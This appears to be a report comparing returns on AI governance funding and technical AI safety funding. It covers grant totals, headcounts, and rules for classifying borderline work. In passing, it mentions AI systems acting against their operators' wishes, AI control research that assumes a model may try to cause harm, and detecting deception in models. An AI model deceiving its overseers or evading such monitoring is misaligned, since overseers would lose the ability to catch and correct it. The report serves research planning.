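# The evidence for comparing returns to AI governance and technical AI safety funding

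## Deciding what is being compared

Money for reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) goes mostly to two kinds of work. Technical safety work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect when they do not. Governance work is research, advice and advocacy meant to change laws, public institutions, international agreements or company rules on AI. The risks range from people misusing a system, for instance to break into computer networks, to systems acting against the wishes of the people who run them. Foundations, governments and private donors cannot pay for everything that might help, so they have to judge what another dollar would achieve in each kind of work. No experiment has measured this, so any estimate has to draw on grant records, staff counts, case histories, surveys of practitioners and calculations that rest on assumptions.

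### The two kinds of work and who pays for them

Technical safety work includes AI control and adversarial robustness. AI control researchers assume that a model might try to cause harm, so they design monitoring and restrictions that would stop it. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), credits the lab Redwood Research with pioneering work on AI control. Adversarial robustness researchers search for inputs that make a system fail, then look for ways to remove the weakness. The nonprofit FAR.AI reports in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its research found critical vulnerabilities even in AI systems with superhuman abilities.

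The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists governance proposals that include licensing regimes and agreements between states. A lawyer who drafts a licensing scheme, under which a company would need permission before releasing a powerful model, is doing policy research. So is a research group that works out terms on which two governments could limit a dangerous kind of AI development. A group that presses legislators or the public to support the licensing scheme is doing advocacy, which is also governance work but needs different staff and leaves different evidence of what it did.

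People use the phrase "AI safety" in different ways. Some mean only technical work, while others include governance and call it "non-technical AI safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for a much wider meaning, covering all efforts to prevent or mitigate harm from AI systems, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. That definition makes governance part of AI safety and adds a large body of academic and public work to the totals for both governance and technical work. A total for "AI safety funding" is therefore hard to interpret unless its compiler states which definition was used.

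Three groups fund this work. Foundations and other philanthropic funders, such as Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, make grants to outside organisations. Developers, the companies that build frontier AI models, employ their own safety and policy staff, and some of their money also reaches outside researchers. Governments run institutes and make grants. In February 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) named the first grantees of its Alignment Project, for which AISI and its partners had by then put together £27 million.

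One organisation can draw on several of these sources. FAR.AI's principal supporters in 2025 included Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, a university research centre, and the AI Safety Fund, which the industry body Frontier Model Forum supports. The $30 million is meant to pay for technical researchers, a new technical governance division, fellowships and workshops. Counting the whole sum as either technical safety or governance funding would require a judgement that is not in the announcement.

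### Average and marginal return

The average return of a field is the good done per dollar spent so far. The marginal return is the good done by the next dollar. If a field achieves *G(x)* good with *x* dollars, its average return is *G(x)/x*, while the return on a further grant of *d* dollars is *[G(x + d) − G(x)]/d*. A funder deciding where to give needs to know the return on a further grant, but most of the available evidence, such as lists of past successes, bears on the average return.

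An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose field A made a major discovery early on, and its best teams now have all the money they can use. Field B spent its first years hiring and building contacts, and now has good candidates it cannot pay. Either field could be technical safety or governance. "Units" here means any agreed measure of good done.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
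| Spent so far | $100 million | $20 million |
| Good done so far | 1,000 units | 80 units |
| Average return per $1 million | 10 units | 4 units |
| Good the next $10 million would do | 20 units | 50 units |
| Marginal return per $1 million | 2 units | 5 units |

A funder with $10 million who relied on the record would choose field A and forgo 30 units. The mistake would be hard to notice afterwards. If each field received another $10 million, A's average would fall to about 9.3 units per million and B's would rise to about 4.3, so A would still have the better record. A budget is best divided when moving a dollar from either field to the other would bring no gain, and a funder cannot find this division from averages alone.

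Real grants are harder to compare because they are not small. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The first $10 million of that grant and the last $10 million may do very different amounts of good, and only the return on the whole grant is relevant to the decision. Coefficient Giving also writes that it does not think every organisation should grow, and that staff time is the main limit on its own impact. A funder with limited staff time may reasonably prefer a field where one investigation leads to a large grant over a field that offers somewhat more good per dollar but only through many small grants.

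The value of the next dollar in either field also depends on what others have already spent in the other. An agreement that slows competition between developers gives technical researchers more time, which may make a given piece of research more useful or less urgent. A technical method for checking what a country's computer chips are doing could make possible an agreement that negotiators would otherwise dismiss.

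### From a grant to lower risk

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a piece of work is supposed to lower risk. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) also includes the assumptions, stated or not, that connect the steps. Its "results chain" runs from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes and impacts. For AI risk, a full comparison would have to follow six links for both governance and technical safety work.

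| Link | Technical safety work | Governance work | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Research grants, developers' safety budgets | Grants to think tanks and campaigns, public budgets | Many foundation grants; little of developers' internal spending |
| People | Researchers, engineers | Policy researchers, lawyers, campaigners, officials | Rough numbers, from staff pages and surveys |
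| Outputs | Papers, software, test results | Reports, draft laws, briefings | Published work; not private advice |
| Adoption | A developer uses a method on its models | A legislature passes a rule, or a company accepts one | Laws; company practice when the company discloses it |
| Changed behaviour | Models misbehave less, or staff catch it sooner | Developers test more, or delay a release | Some of it, through tests and audits |
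| Lower risk | A smaller chance of catastrophe | A smaller chance of catastrophe | Nothing directly; people can only estimate it |

The last link, the reduction in risk, cannot be measured directly because the catastrophes that most concern these funders have not happened. An insurer can count house fires before and after a new building code, but there is no comparable data on loss of control over an advanced AI system. Any claim that a grant cut the risk by a given amount is therefore an inference from the earlier links and a belief about how they connect to the last one.

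Stopping at an earlier link does not make the comparison neutral, because the two fields' work becomes visible at different points. Technical groups publish much of what they produce, while a policy adviser's most useful work may be a conversation with a minister. A law is on the public record once passed, but a company can start using a safety method without announcing it. Counting papers will therefore tend to favour technical work, and counting adopted rules will tend to favour governance. Visible results can also be harmful, and the OECD definition of results includes negative and unintended ones. Both fields can produce these. A safety method may make a risky product easier to sell, and a badly written law may lock in the wrong test for years.

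Even when a change is visible, someone still has to work out why it happened. The Government of Canada's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation* distinguishes measuring a programme's expected results from attributing them to what the programme did. In an experiment, a comparison group that did not receive the programme helps with attribution by standing in for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the grant or the work. Nobody can rerun the history of AI without a given research group, so a grant assessor has to imagine that case.

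The value of a grant can depend heavily on what would have happened without it. Suppose a grant pays for a new way of detecting deception in a model, and a developer would have found the same method nine months later. The grant then made the method available nine months earlier. If another foundation would have paid for the project anyway, the first foundation's grant in effect freed money for whatever the other foundation supported instead.

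Attribution means deciding how much of a result is owed to a given organisation or grant. *Overview*, a brief on strategies for causal attribution, notes that attribution does not require a single cause and recommends checking the intermediate links in the causal chain as well as its start and end. The difference between attribution and counterfactual impact matters when several groups work together. If three organisations campaign for a law that would have failed without any one of them, each can truthfully say that there would have been no law without it, but giving each full credit would count the same law three times. For a donor deciding on the next dollar, the counterfactual is more useful. Shares of credit become necessary when someone compares a whole field's total results with its total cost.

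### Work that belongs to both sides or to neither

Many organisations do work that could fall under either definition. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to draw the boundary between the two fields. It defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, and technical AI governance as the technical analysis and tools that support it. According to the paper, technical AI governance differs from safety research because it does not directly aim to make AI systems safer. It can show where rules are needed, give decision-makers better information, or provide the means to enforce a rule.

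It is hard to sort a list of grants into governance and safety by purpose. Reuel and colleagues' map of governance work includes models that resist malicious modification, methods for making a model forget what it has learned, and defences against theft, all of which could also count as safety research. They acknowledge the overlap in a footnote, where they include measures that directly improve safety when these also support governance. Two teams could run the same experiment and be classified differently because their proposals stated different purposes.

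Technical research that supports regulation is the clearest case of overlap. Governments have shown interest in requiring watermarks, hidden signals that mark a text or image as AI-generated, but current methods may not work well enough. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical research and talent that AI governance needs, finds that recent policy often depends on technical solutions that may not exist yet. An engineer who builds one is doing technical work that makes a law workable. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance includes technical AI governance alongside law and international coordination, so at least one major funder pays for this work as governance.

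Model evaluation means testing an AI system for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Reuel and colleagues place it under governance because officials need the results to decide when to act, but the best-known headcount of the field includes specialist testing groups such as METR and Apollo Research in its technical list. Both choices are defensible, because the same test result can prompt a developer to retrain a model and give a regulator grounds to restrict it.

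Security is similarly hard to classify. Protecting a model from theft doesn't change the model's behavior or any law, so on a strict reading it belongs to neither technical safety nor governance. Reuel and colleagues count it as technical governance. Coefficient Giving reports its security spending in a single total with technical safety and field-building.

Field-building covers training, fellowships, workspaces and similar support that adds people to either kind of work. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invited applications across technical alignment research, model evaluation, forecasting, governance and information security. Open Philanthropy expected many of the grants to pay for direct work as well as capacity building. It may take years to find out where trainees end up. Some funders avoid assigning field-building to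 either kind of work by giving it a separate heading. ResearchConnect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, a listing for grant applicants, lists capacity building separately from technical safety research and governance.

Forecasting, such as estimating how fast AI abilities will grow, informs both governance and technical safety work but is neither. Reuel and colleagues classify predicting future developments as part of technical governance, under monitoring of the AI ecosystem. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which announces a new grantmaking fund, groups forecasting with field-building as a supporting field, alongside the fund's main interests in technical safety and governance.

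Government institutes combine several of these activities. AISI tests models, researches safeguards and alignment, and informs policymakers about the risks. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* identifies Jade Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so her salary could be counted as either technical safety or governance spending.

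The same headcount lists technical and non-technical organisations separately, but Epoch AI (a research group that collects data on AI progress), AISI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear on both lists. Their staff are not necessarily counted twice, because the compiler made a separate staff estimate for each list. For AISI, the estimates are 50 technical and 25 non-technical staff. However, this division is an outsider's judgment. MIRI differs because its technical entry ends in 2024, the year its entry as an advocacy organisation begins.

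The rule for borderline work is to state every result twice, once with all of that work counted as technical and once with all of it counted as governance, and never to count the same dollar or person on both sides at once. Suppose a count finds 60 people in clearly technical jobs, 25 in clearly governance jobs and 15 in between. There are 1.5 technical workers for each governance worker if the 15 count as governance, and 3 if they count as technical. A conclusion that holds at both ratios doesn't depend on how the borderline jobs are classified, but a conclusion that holds at only one does. The same rule applies to returns, except that the costs and results of a piece of work must also go on the same side. A comparison that charged model evaluation to technical safety but credited the resulting regulations to governance would make governance look cheap only because its costs were counted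 elsewhere.

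## Counting the money

Spending on AI risk has grown so quickly that a total from 2024 is a poor guide to 2026. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by late summer 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Less than a year earlier, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) had called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". These totals don't separate governance funding from technical safety funding.

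### What the largest total covers

Coefficient Giving describes this money as its "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work". It also funds governance, which that description leaves out. In its call for governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving expected typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It has hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

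Read literally, the label excludes grants for policy research and advocacy. But the same update lists as an example a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, whose data on AI progress serve policymakers as well as researchers, and field-building grants can train policy staff. The $1 billion therefore covers more than technical work, but it is unclear from the update whether it includes governance grants.

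A 2026 digest of AI safety funders adds up the 2025 grants published by two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which covers governance, and arrives at about $400 million in 226 grants. Subtracting the $351 million from this total does not give governance spending, because the public records omit unpublished grants and the second fund covers global catastrophic risks in general. The true governance figure could be higher or lower than the remaining $49 million.

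The gaps are wider for 2024. The funder's grants database shows about $28 million for technical safety, but the funder itself reported about $50 million for that year, and its recent total, which includes security and field-building, is $168 million. The largest figure is six times the smallest, though each could be correct under its own definition.

Older records do not help much in separating governance funding from technical funding. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, filed a university project on computational complexity theory, a $37,000 grant for AI benchmarks and a $500,000 leadership training programme under one heading, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". To tell the two kinds of funding apart, a researcher has to read the grants one at a time.

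### The other funders

The same digest covers ten other funders. Its compiler warns that many of the numbers are best guesses from public information and that some money appears in more than one row. The table below lists the rows that have figures for both years.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | In line with the funder's own forecast |
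| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60M | $350M | First-half growth of a running total, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | Guess from $130M announced so far and a $1B plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M | Middle of an announced range of $20M to $40M |
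| Lightcone Commons, a platform for several donors | $0 | $20M | Expected size of its first round |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| Manifund, an open grantmaking platform | $6M | $6M | First-half giving, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | $0 | $4M | A plan to give ten times its earlier $400,000 |

These rows add up to about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly three quarters of the 2025 total and a little over half of the 2026 total. The overlap between rows is probably small relative to these totals, and the compiler agrees. It matters more when dividing the money between governance and technical safety, because a few million dollars can be a large part of what a small funder gives to governance.

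Some rows also include money for other causes. The digest is meant to cover only AI safety, but its $35 million for SFF is roughly the whole 2025 round, of which about $29 million went to AI. Longview's own figure for 2025 is over $50 million, which covers projects on catastrophic risks including nuclear weapons. The OpenAI Foundation's AI programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as model safety. Treating the 2026 column as money for governance and technical safety would therefore overstate both.

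At least one new governance funding call has opened since these estimates. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI development safe. The deadline is 23 October 2026. Astralis runs the call with Macroscopic Ventures, so Macroscopic's row may already include part of the $10 million.

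### Attempts at a split

The most detailed public attempt to sort the funding by type of work is a dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026. For 2023, it lists $18.4 million for governance and $24.6 million for technical safety, so governance made up 43% of the combined total. Its governance total rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $1.5 million in 2020, $3.6 million in 2021 and $10.3 million in 2022.

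The 2023 figures cannot cover the whole field. They total $43 million, but Open Philanthropy alone spent about $46 million on AI safety that year, and SFF gave roughly $30 million. Across all years, the dataset records $763.6 million in grants to named recipients or programmes in only 79 entries. SFF made more than 79 recommendations in 2025 alone, so some entries must combine many grants.

Field-building is the largest category over all years, at $326 million. That figure grew when the compiler added organisations that pass grants on to others and big government programmes, such as the £100 million that the UK announced in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI. AISI's mix of duties fits the field-building label loosely at best. For some of its charts, the dataset also groups field-building with governance, and model evaluation with technical work. The split between governance and technical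 funding is very different under these broad groups than under the narrower categories.

The way a dataset counts one large grant can greatly change its yearly totals. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. According to the dataset's text, this was the largest governance grant of its period, but the published yearly series omits 2019. Spread evenly, the grant would come to $11 million a year, more than the dataset's total governance figure for 2020, 2021 or 2022. The compiler must therefore have counted all of it in 2019 or left it out of the series.

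If CSET spent the money evenly from 2019 to 2023, governance work in 2023 had $29.4 million, more than the $24.6 million for technical safety. Spreading technical safety grants over their terms would change that total too. For example, an $11 million, five-year grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021 would add $2.2 million to 2023, while multi-year grants made in 2023 would count for less. A proper correction needs the length of every grant, but spreading the CSET grant alone changes which field looks larger, so the 43% share is weak evidence of their relative size.

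### Developers, governments and politics

Developers' own safety spending may be larger than many of the sums above, but the public estimates are old. One estimate puts it at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, based on the likely size of the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture, and a cost per employee of about twice the gross salary. It assumes 10 to 40 safety staff at Anthropic, which then had 164 employees, and its author thinks it understates spending on computing. The estimate is far too old to use for 2026, and because it leaves out the companies' policy staff, it could not show the split between governance and technical spending even for its own year.

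Some developer funding reaches outside researchers, though not always as cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. The credits may cost the company less than their face value, and researchers can spend them only on that service. A promise of computing power can be even harder to value. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, without giving a dollar figure, and it disbanded the team in May 2024.

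Investors have also put about $268 million into companies that sell AI security tools or study how models work internally. Unlike grantmakers, these investors expect a profit. Nearly all of the money goes to technical work, since security products are easier to sell than policy work. Counting it alongside grants would make technical safety look better funded without showing that donors prefer it.

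Governments also provide large sums, but it is often unclear whether the money is for governance or technical work. AISI has a budget of about £50 million a year. Canada has set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for its AI safety institute, and Australia has set aside 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years for its own. The UK's research agency ARIA has set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. These are programme budgets, and actual spending may differ. The event dataset lists the Canadian and Australian money under model evaluation, which it counts as technical, but institutes of this kind also advise officials.

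The UK's Alignment Project is easier to classify because almost all of it counts as technical work, although one project, led by economists, also aims to give policymakers tools for governing AI behaviour. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund started with over £15 million in July 2025 and grew to £27 million with help from new partners. AISI chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes the £27 million as available funding and says that a second round was due in summer 2026, so the first 60 grants may have used only part of it.

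Political spending is the largest gap in the governance figures. Foundation grant lists miss much of it because some partisan organisations, and especially candidates, cannot accept certain kinds of institutional money and depend on small donors, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* explains. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, also try to influence developers through policy advocacy and lobbying. The totals given so far would not reliably include donations to candidates or lobbyists' fees.

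Companies that oppose new rules also spend money on AI policy. This shouldn't be counted as governance spending, because some of it pays for the opposite result, but it still affects what a safety donor's next dollar can do. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that high-profile industry spending has already led candidates to avoid the subject of AI, and that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington are in a position to use new safety money. The shares calculated later exclude political spending because neither side has a reliable dollar total to compare with the grant figures. This exclusion probably makes the governance share too low.

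Western grant lists also contain little about China. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent AI safety work there has "basically no money", partly because Chinese charity law makes independent organisations hard to fund. The government leads on safety work, and some companies try to sell safety as a service. A worldwide split between governance and technical funding would need to include this government and company spending, which does not pass through foundations.

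### Errors in grant data

Committed money may arrive late or never. The clearest example is the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed. At its launch in 2022, the fund announced plans to give about $160 million, but the AI safety grants that can be traced by name total $18.7 million. FTX went bankrupt that November, and some recipients had to return money. Counting the pledge would have overstated the fund's AI safety spending more than eightfold, though the comparison is loose because the pledge was not limited to AI.

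The commitments of 2026 carry a similar risk. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several large safety funders have much of their wealth tied to AI. Tuna and Moskovitz, for instance, moved an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, according to Forbes India. Much of the expected new money also depends on share prices. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) describes a possible $40 billion a year that depends on two stock-market listings. Anthropic had gone public by late November 2026, but money that its shareholders might give should be treated as a forecast rather than counted as funding.

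Multi-year grants distort yearly comparisons even when they are paid in full. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Epoch's share of the combined commitment is 49%, but its share of the yearly funding is only 39%, because Redwood receives about $35 million a year and Epoch about $23 million. Stan reports Redwood's grant as $36 million, which could be one year of the two-year sum or a separate grant, so counting both figures might count the same money twice.

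Public lists omit private grants, which are unlikely to be a random sample of all grants. Longview runs one public fund, which received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, about 3% of the more than $50 million Longview directed that year. The fund made six grants, some for policy work in the United States and Europe and some for research on what AI systems can do. Longview reports on its private funds only to donors, which lets it support confidential projects. It lists US policy advocacy among the underfunded areas its AI team supported. If advocacy groups want privacy more often than research labs do, public lists understate governance funding.

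Regranting means that one organisation receives money and passes it on to others. For example, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI gave the money to the Alignment Project, the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administers the grant, and AISI runs the fund that chooses the projects. A careless count could include the same $7.5 million four times, under OpenAI, Renaissance Philanthropy, AISI and a university. Schmidt Sciences also supports the Alignment Project and has its own row in the funder table.

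Regranting can also move money from one field to the other. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists CSET, the policy centre with the $55 million grant, as a funder, so money that a donor gave to a governance organisation could end up paying for technical research. Money in pooled platforms may be counted twice. Lightcone Commons draws its first money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others, so a dollar there may also be in the total for SFF or Coefficient Giving. Zvi's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* gives fees of 2% for evaluators and 3% for the platform, which would come to at most $1 million of a $20 million round.

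An organisation can spend general support as it likes, so if it does both governance and technical safety work, the grant record does not show which kind the money paid for. A grant's label can also go out of date when the organisation changes its work, as MIRI did in 2024. The most extreme case is the $30 million in general support that Open Philanthropy gave in 2017 to OpenAI, which is now one of the largest AI developers. That grant makes up most of the increase in Open Philanthropy's recorded technical safety giving that year, from $6.6 million to $43.2 million.

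Currency conversion adds a smaller error. Business Today converts the Alignment Project's £27 million to $34 million. AISI reports OpenAI's $7.5 million as £5.6 million, and at that exchange rate the whole fund would be worth about $36 million.

### A governance share as a range

Counting borderline work first on one side and then on the other gives a range instead of a single share. An analyst used a similar method for SFF's 2025 round, sorting the 89 recommended organisations by cause. The minimum for each cause counts only organisations that clearly work mainly on it. The maximum adds the full amount for every organisation that has it as one of two causes. For AI, the minimum was $28.2 million (82% of the round), the maximum was $30.6 million (89%), and the average of the two was $29.4 million (86%). The range is narrow because few organisations combine AI with another cause.

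Those totals do not separate AI governance funding from technical funding, but the same method can separate them for grants with a known recipient and amount. Zvi (2025) draws on experience as an SFF recommender in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, which shows why a rule for classifying grants needs a middle category. The post has separate groups for non-technical AI work, mathematical research and organisations that regrant, and it lists one organisation twice because that organisation also advises donors. This report uses the following rule.

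1. If a grant has a stated purpose, code the purpose. If it is general support, code what the organisation did in the two years around the grant.
2. Code it as governance if nearly all of that work is policy research, advice or advocacy.
3. Code it as technical if nearly all of it is research or engineering on how AI systems behave. Training and recruitment for such research also count as technical.
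4. Code everything else as mixed, including model evaluation, forecasting, and training for both fields.
5. Count each dollar once, at the organisation that finally spends it.

If *G*, *T* and *M* are the dollars coded as governance, technical and mixed, the minimum governance share is *G/(G + T + M)* and the maximum is *(G + M)/(G + T + M)*. The middle figure assigns half of the mixed money to each side. The width of the range equals the mixed share of the money.

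Nine grants that Open Philanthropy and SFF made in 2023 show the rule at work.

| Recipient | Amount | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for Responsible AI | $250,000 | Governance |
| EleutherAI, for interpretability research | $2,600,000 | Technical |
| Epoch | $6,900,000 | Mixed: data and forecasting |
| Center for AI Safety | $4,000,000 | Mixed: research, field-building and advocacy |
| Apollo Research | $882,000 | Mixed: model evaluation |
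| FAR AI | $460,000 | Mixed: research and workshops |
| AI Impacts | $341,000 | Mixed: forecasting |
| Alignment Research Center, evaluations team | $325,000 | Mixed: model evaluation |
| Conjecture, for the SERI MATS training programme | $245,000 | Mixed: field-building |

The nine grants total $16.0 million, of which $0.25 million is governance, $2.6 million is technical and $13.15 million is mixed. Governance's share is 2% if none of the mixed money is counted as governance, 43% if half is and 84% if all is. The 43% figure matches the event dataset's share for 2023, but this is a coincidence, because the grants are examples from a guide for applicants rather than a random sample, and splitting mixed money in half is only a convention.

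Four large grants from 2026 give a much narrower range. Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, at least $70 million to Redwood Research, $68 million to Epoch AI, and an initial $10 million to an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. None of these grants is clearly for governance, and only the Epoch grant is mixed under the rule. The governance share is therefore between 0% and 22%, with a midpoint of 11%. All four are examples from an update about technical safety, security and field-building, so this range does not describe Coefficient Giving's grantmaking as a whole.

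The method also gives a rough check on the event dataset, which assigns $680 million to particular types of work over all years. Of that, $326 million is field-building and about $97 million is model evaluation. If both categories are treated as mixed, they alone make the range for the governance share at least 62 percentage points wide.

Better information about a few large grants would narrow such a range, though more grants might not. Epoch and the Center for AI Safety received $10.9 million of the $13.15 million in mixed money in the nine 2023 grants. If both organisations disclosed how they split their spending between governance and technical work, the range would shrink from 82 percentage points to 14.

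## Counting the people

Headcounts can fill some of the gaps in the grant records, because someone whose salary comes from a private grant may still appear on a staff page. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), meaning one person working full time or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same amount. The best-known headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), estimates that about 600 FTEs did technical safety work and 500 did governance and other "non-technical" work. McAleese's 2022 count was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical. Taken at face value, technical safety work doubled in three years while non-technical work grew fivefold.

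### The count of September 2025

Stephen McAleese found organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results. He then looked at each organisation's staff page, its LinkedIn presence and the people behind its published work, and made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at the number of people. For developers, he worked partly from their research agendas. For organisations with broader interests, he also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

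Versions of the post give slightly different totals. One lists 620 technical FTEs at organisations that were still active and 489 non-technical FTEs. Its technical table includes Apart Research, a research group, twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. After a reader asked about this, McAleese replaced the two rows with one row of 30 FTEs, and the corrected technical total is 604. The corrected post mentions 500 FTEs at 49 non-technical organisations, but its table still shows 489 FTEs at 45 organisations.

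McAleese fitted curves to the data and found growth of 21% a year in technical FTEs and 24% a year in technical organisations. For non-technical work, he gives about 30% a year for both. These rates are weak evidence because his model counts each organisation's present staff in every year since its founding, which makes the early totals too high and later growth look too slow. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety staff in the data from 2010 onwards. One reader who knew the field in 2015 recalled at most 30 people doing this kind of research, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

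Comparing the 2022 and 2025 headline figures avoids that problem and implies growth of about 26% a year for technical safety and 71% for governance, but the two counts used different lists and different guesses. For example, the 2022 count used an estimate of about 5 people for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, while the 2025 table lists 25. Governance work has probably still grown a great deal. McAleese found 45 researchers with an "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, though some of them may have adopted the label for work they were already doing.

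### Who is missing and who should not be there

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) objected that McAleese had counted only the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that many academics do the same work without using the label. McAleese accepted this and said he might add an "other" category. The same researcher pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, and put CHAI's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with 10 in the table. The corrected version still lists 10, and its only technical entry at a Chinese university is a group at Peking University.

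The errors in the governance count include overcounting. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre estimated that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs worked specifically on the governance of advanced AI, and expected the same problem at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he could lower the figure. Another reader noted that social scientists have written a very large literature on AI governance, and the count also omits most of these academics.

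One reader tried to estimate the undercount from changes in McAleese's figures for past years. The 2025 post shows more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, whereas the 2022 post showed fewer than 50. If each new count includes people the previous one missed, the current total could be too low by 50% to 100%. However, part of the increase comes from a change in method. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, so it gave lower figures for early years even where the list of organisations was the same.

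AI developers are the largest source of uncertainty in these counts. The non-technical table lists 10 FTEs each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but has no entry for Anthropic. The technical table lists 15 for OpenAI, 30 for Google DeepMind and 40 for Anthropic. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a newer count, from March 2026, that covers only developers. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. It found 119 at Anthropic, about three times McAleese's figure of 40.

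Glass.ai used a broader definition than McAleese. It included security work, temporary fellows and people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), so the two counts cover different groups. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Mint that the estimates were too low but declined to give their own.

### A recount

Reclassifying a few organisations can change which field is larger. The table starts from McAleese's figures. The "model evaluation bodies" are METR (31 FTEs), Apollo Research (19) and the technical staff of AISI (50). "All borderline staff" adds AISI's 25 non-technical staff and two forecasting groups, Epoch AI and AI Impacts.

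| Count | Technical | Governance | Technical FTEs per governance FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version with the duplicate | 620 | 489 | 1.27 |
| The same, with model evaluation bodies moved to governance | 520 | 589 | 0.88 |
| Corrected version | 604 | 489 | 1.24 |
| Corrected, all borderline staff counted as technical | 652 | 441 | 1.48 |
| Corrected, all borderline staff counted as governance | 499 | 594 | 0.84 |
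| Corrected, with Glass.ai's figure for developers | 892 | 489 | 1.82 |
| The same, with model evaluation bodies moved to governance | 792 | 589 | 1.34 |

Moving three organisations between fields reverses which field is larger. The duplicate row and the corrections that readers proposed for single organisations have little effect on the ratio. Raising CHAI's count to 18 FTEs and cutting the Leverhulme Centre's to 6 would give 612 technical and 470 governance FTEs, or 1.30 to 1.

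Glass.ai's figure has a bigger effect. With 373 safety staff at the developers instead of McAleese's 85, technical safety stays ahead even when the model evaluation bodies are counted as governance. But a foundation does not normally pay the salaries of developers' staff or civil servants. Without the developers and the British, American and EU government bodies, the corrected table has 463 technical and 384 governance FTEs. Counting METR and Apollo Research as governance changes these totals to 413 and 434. Among the organisations that a donor might fund, the two fields were therefore about the same size in 2025, and these counts do not show that either was shorter of people than the other.

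### Researchers and advocates

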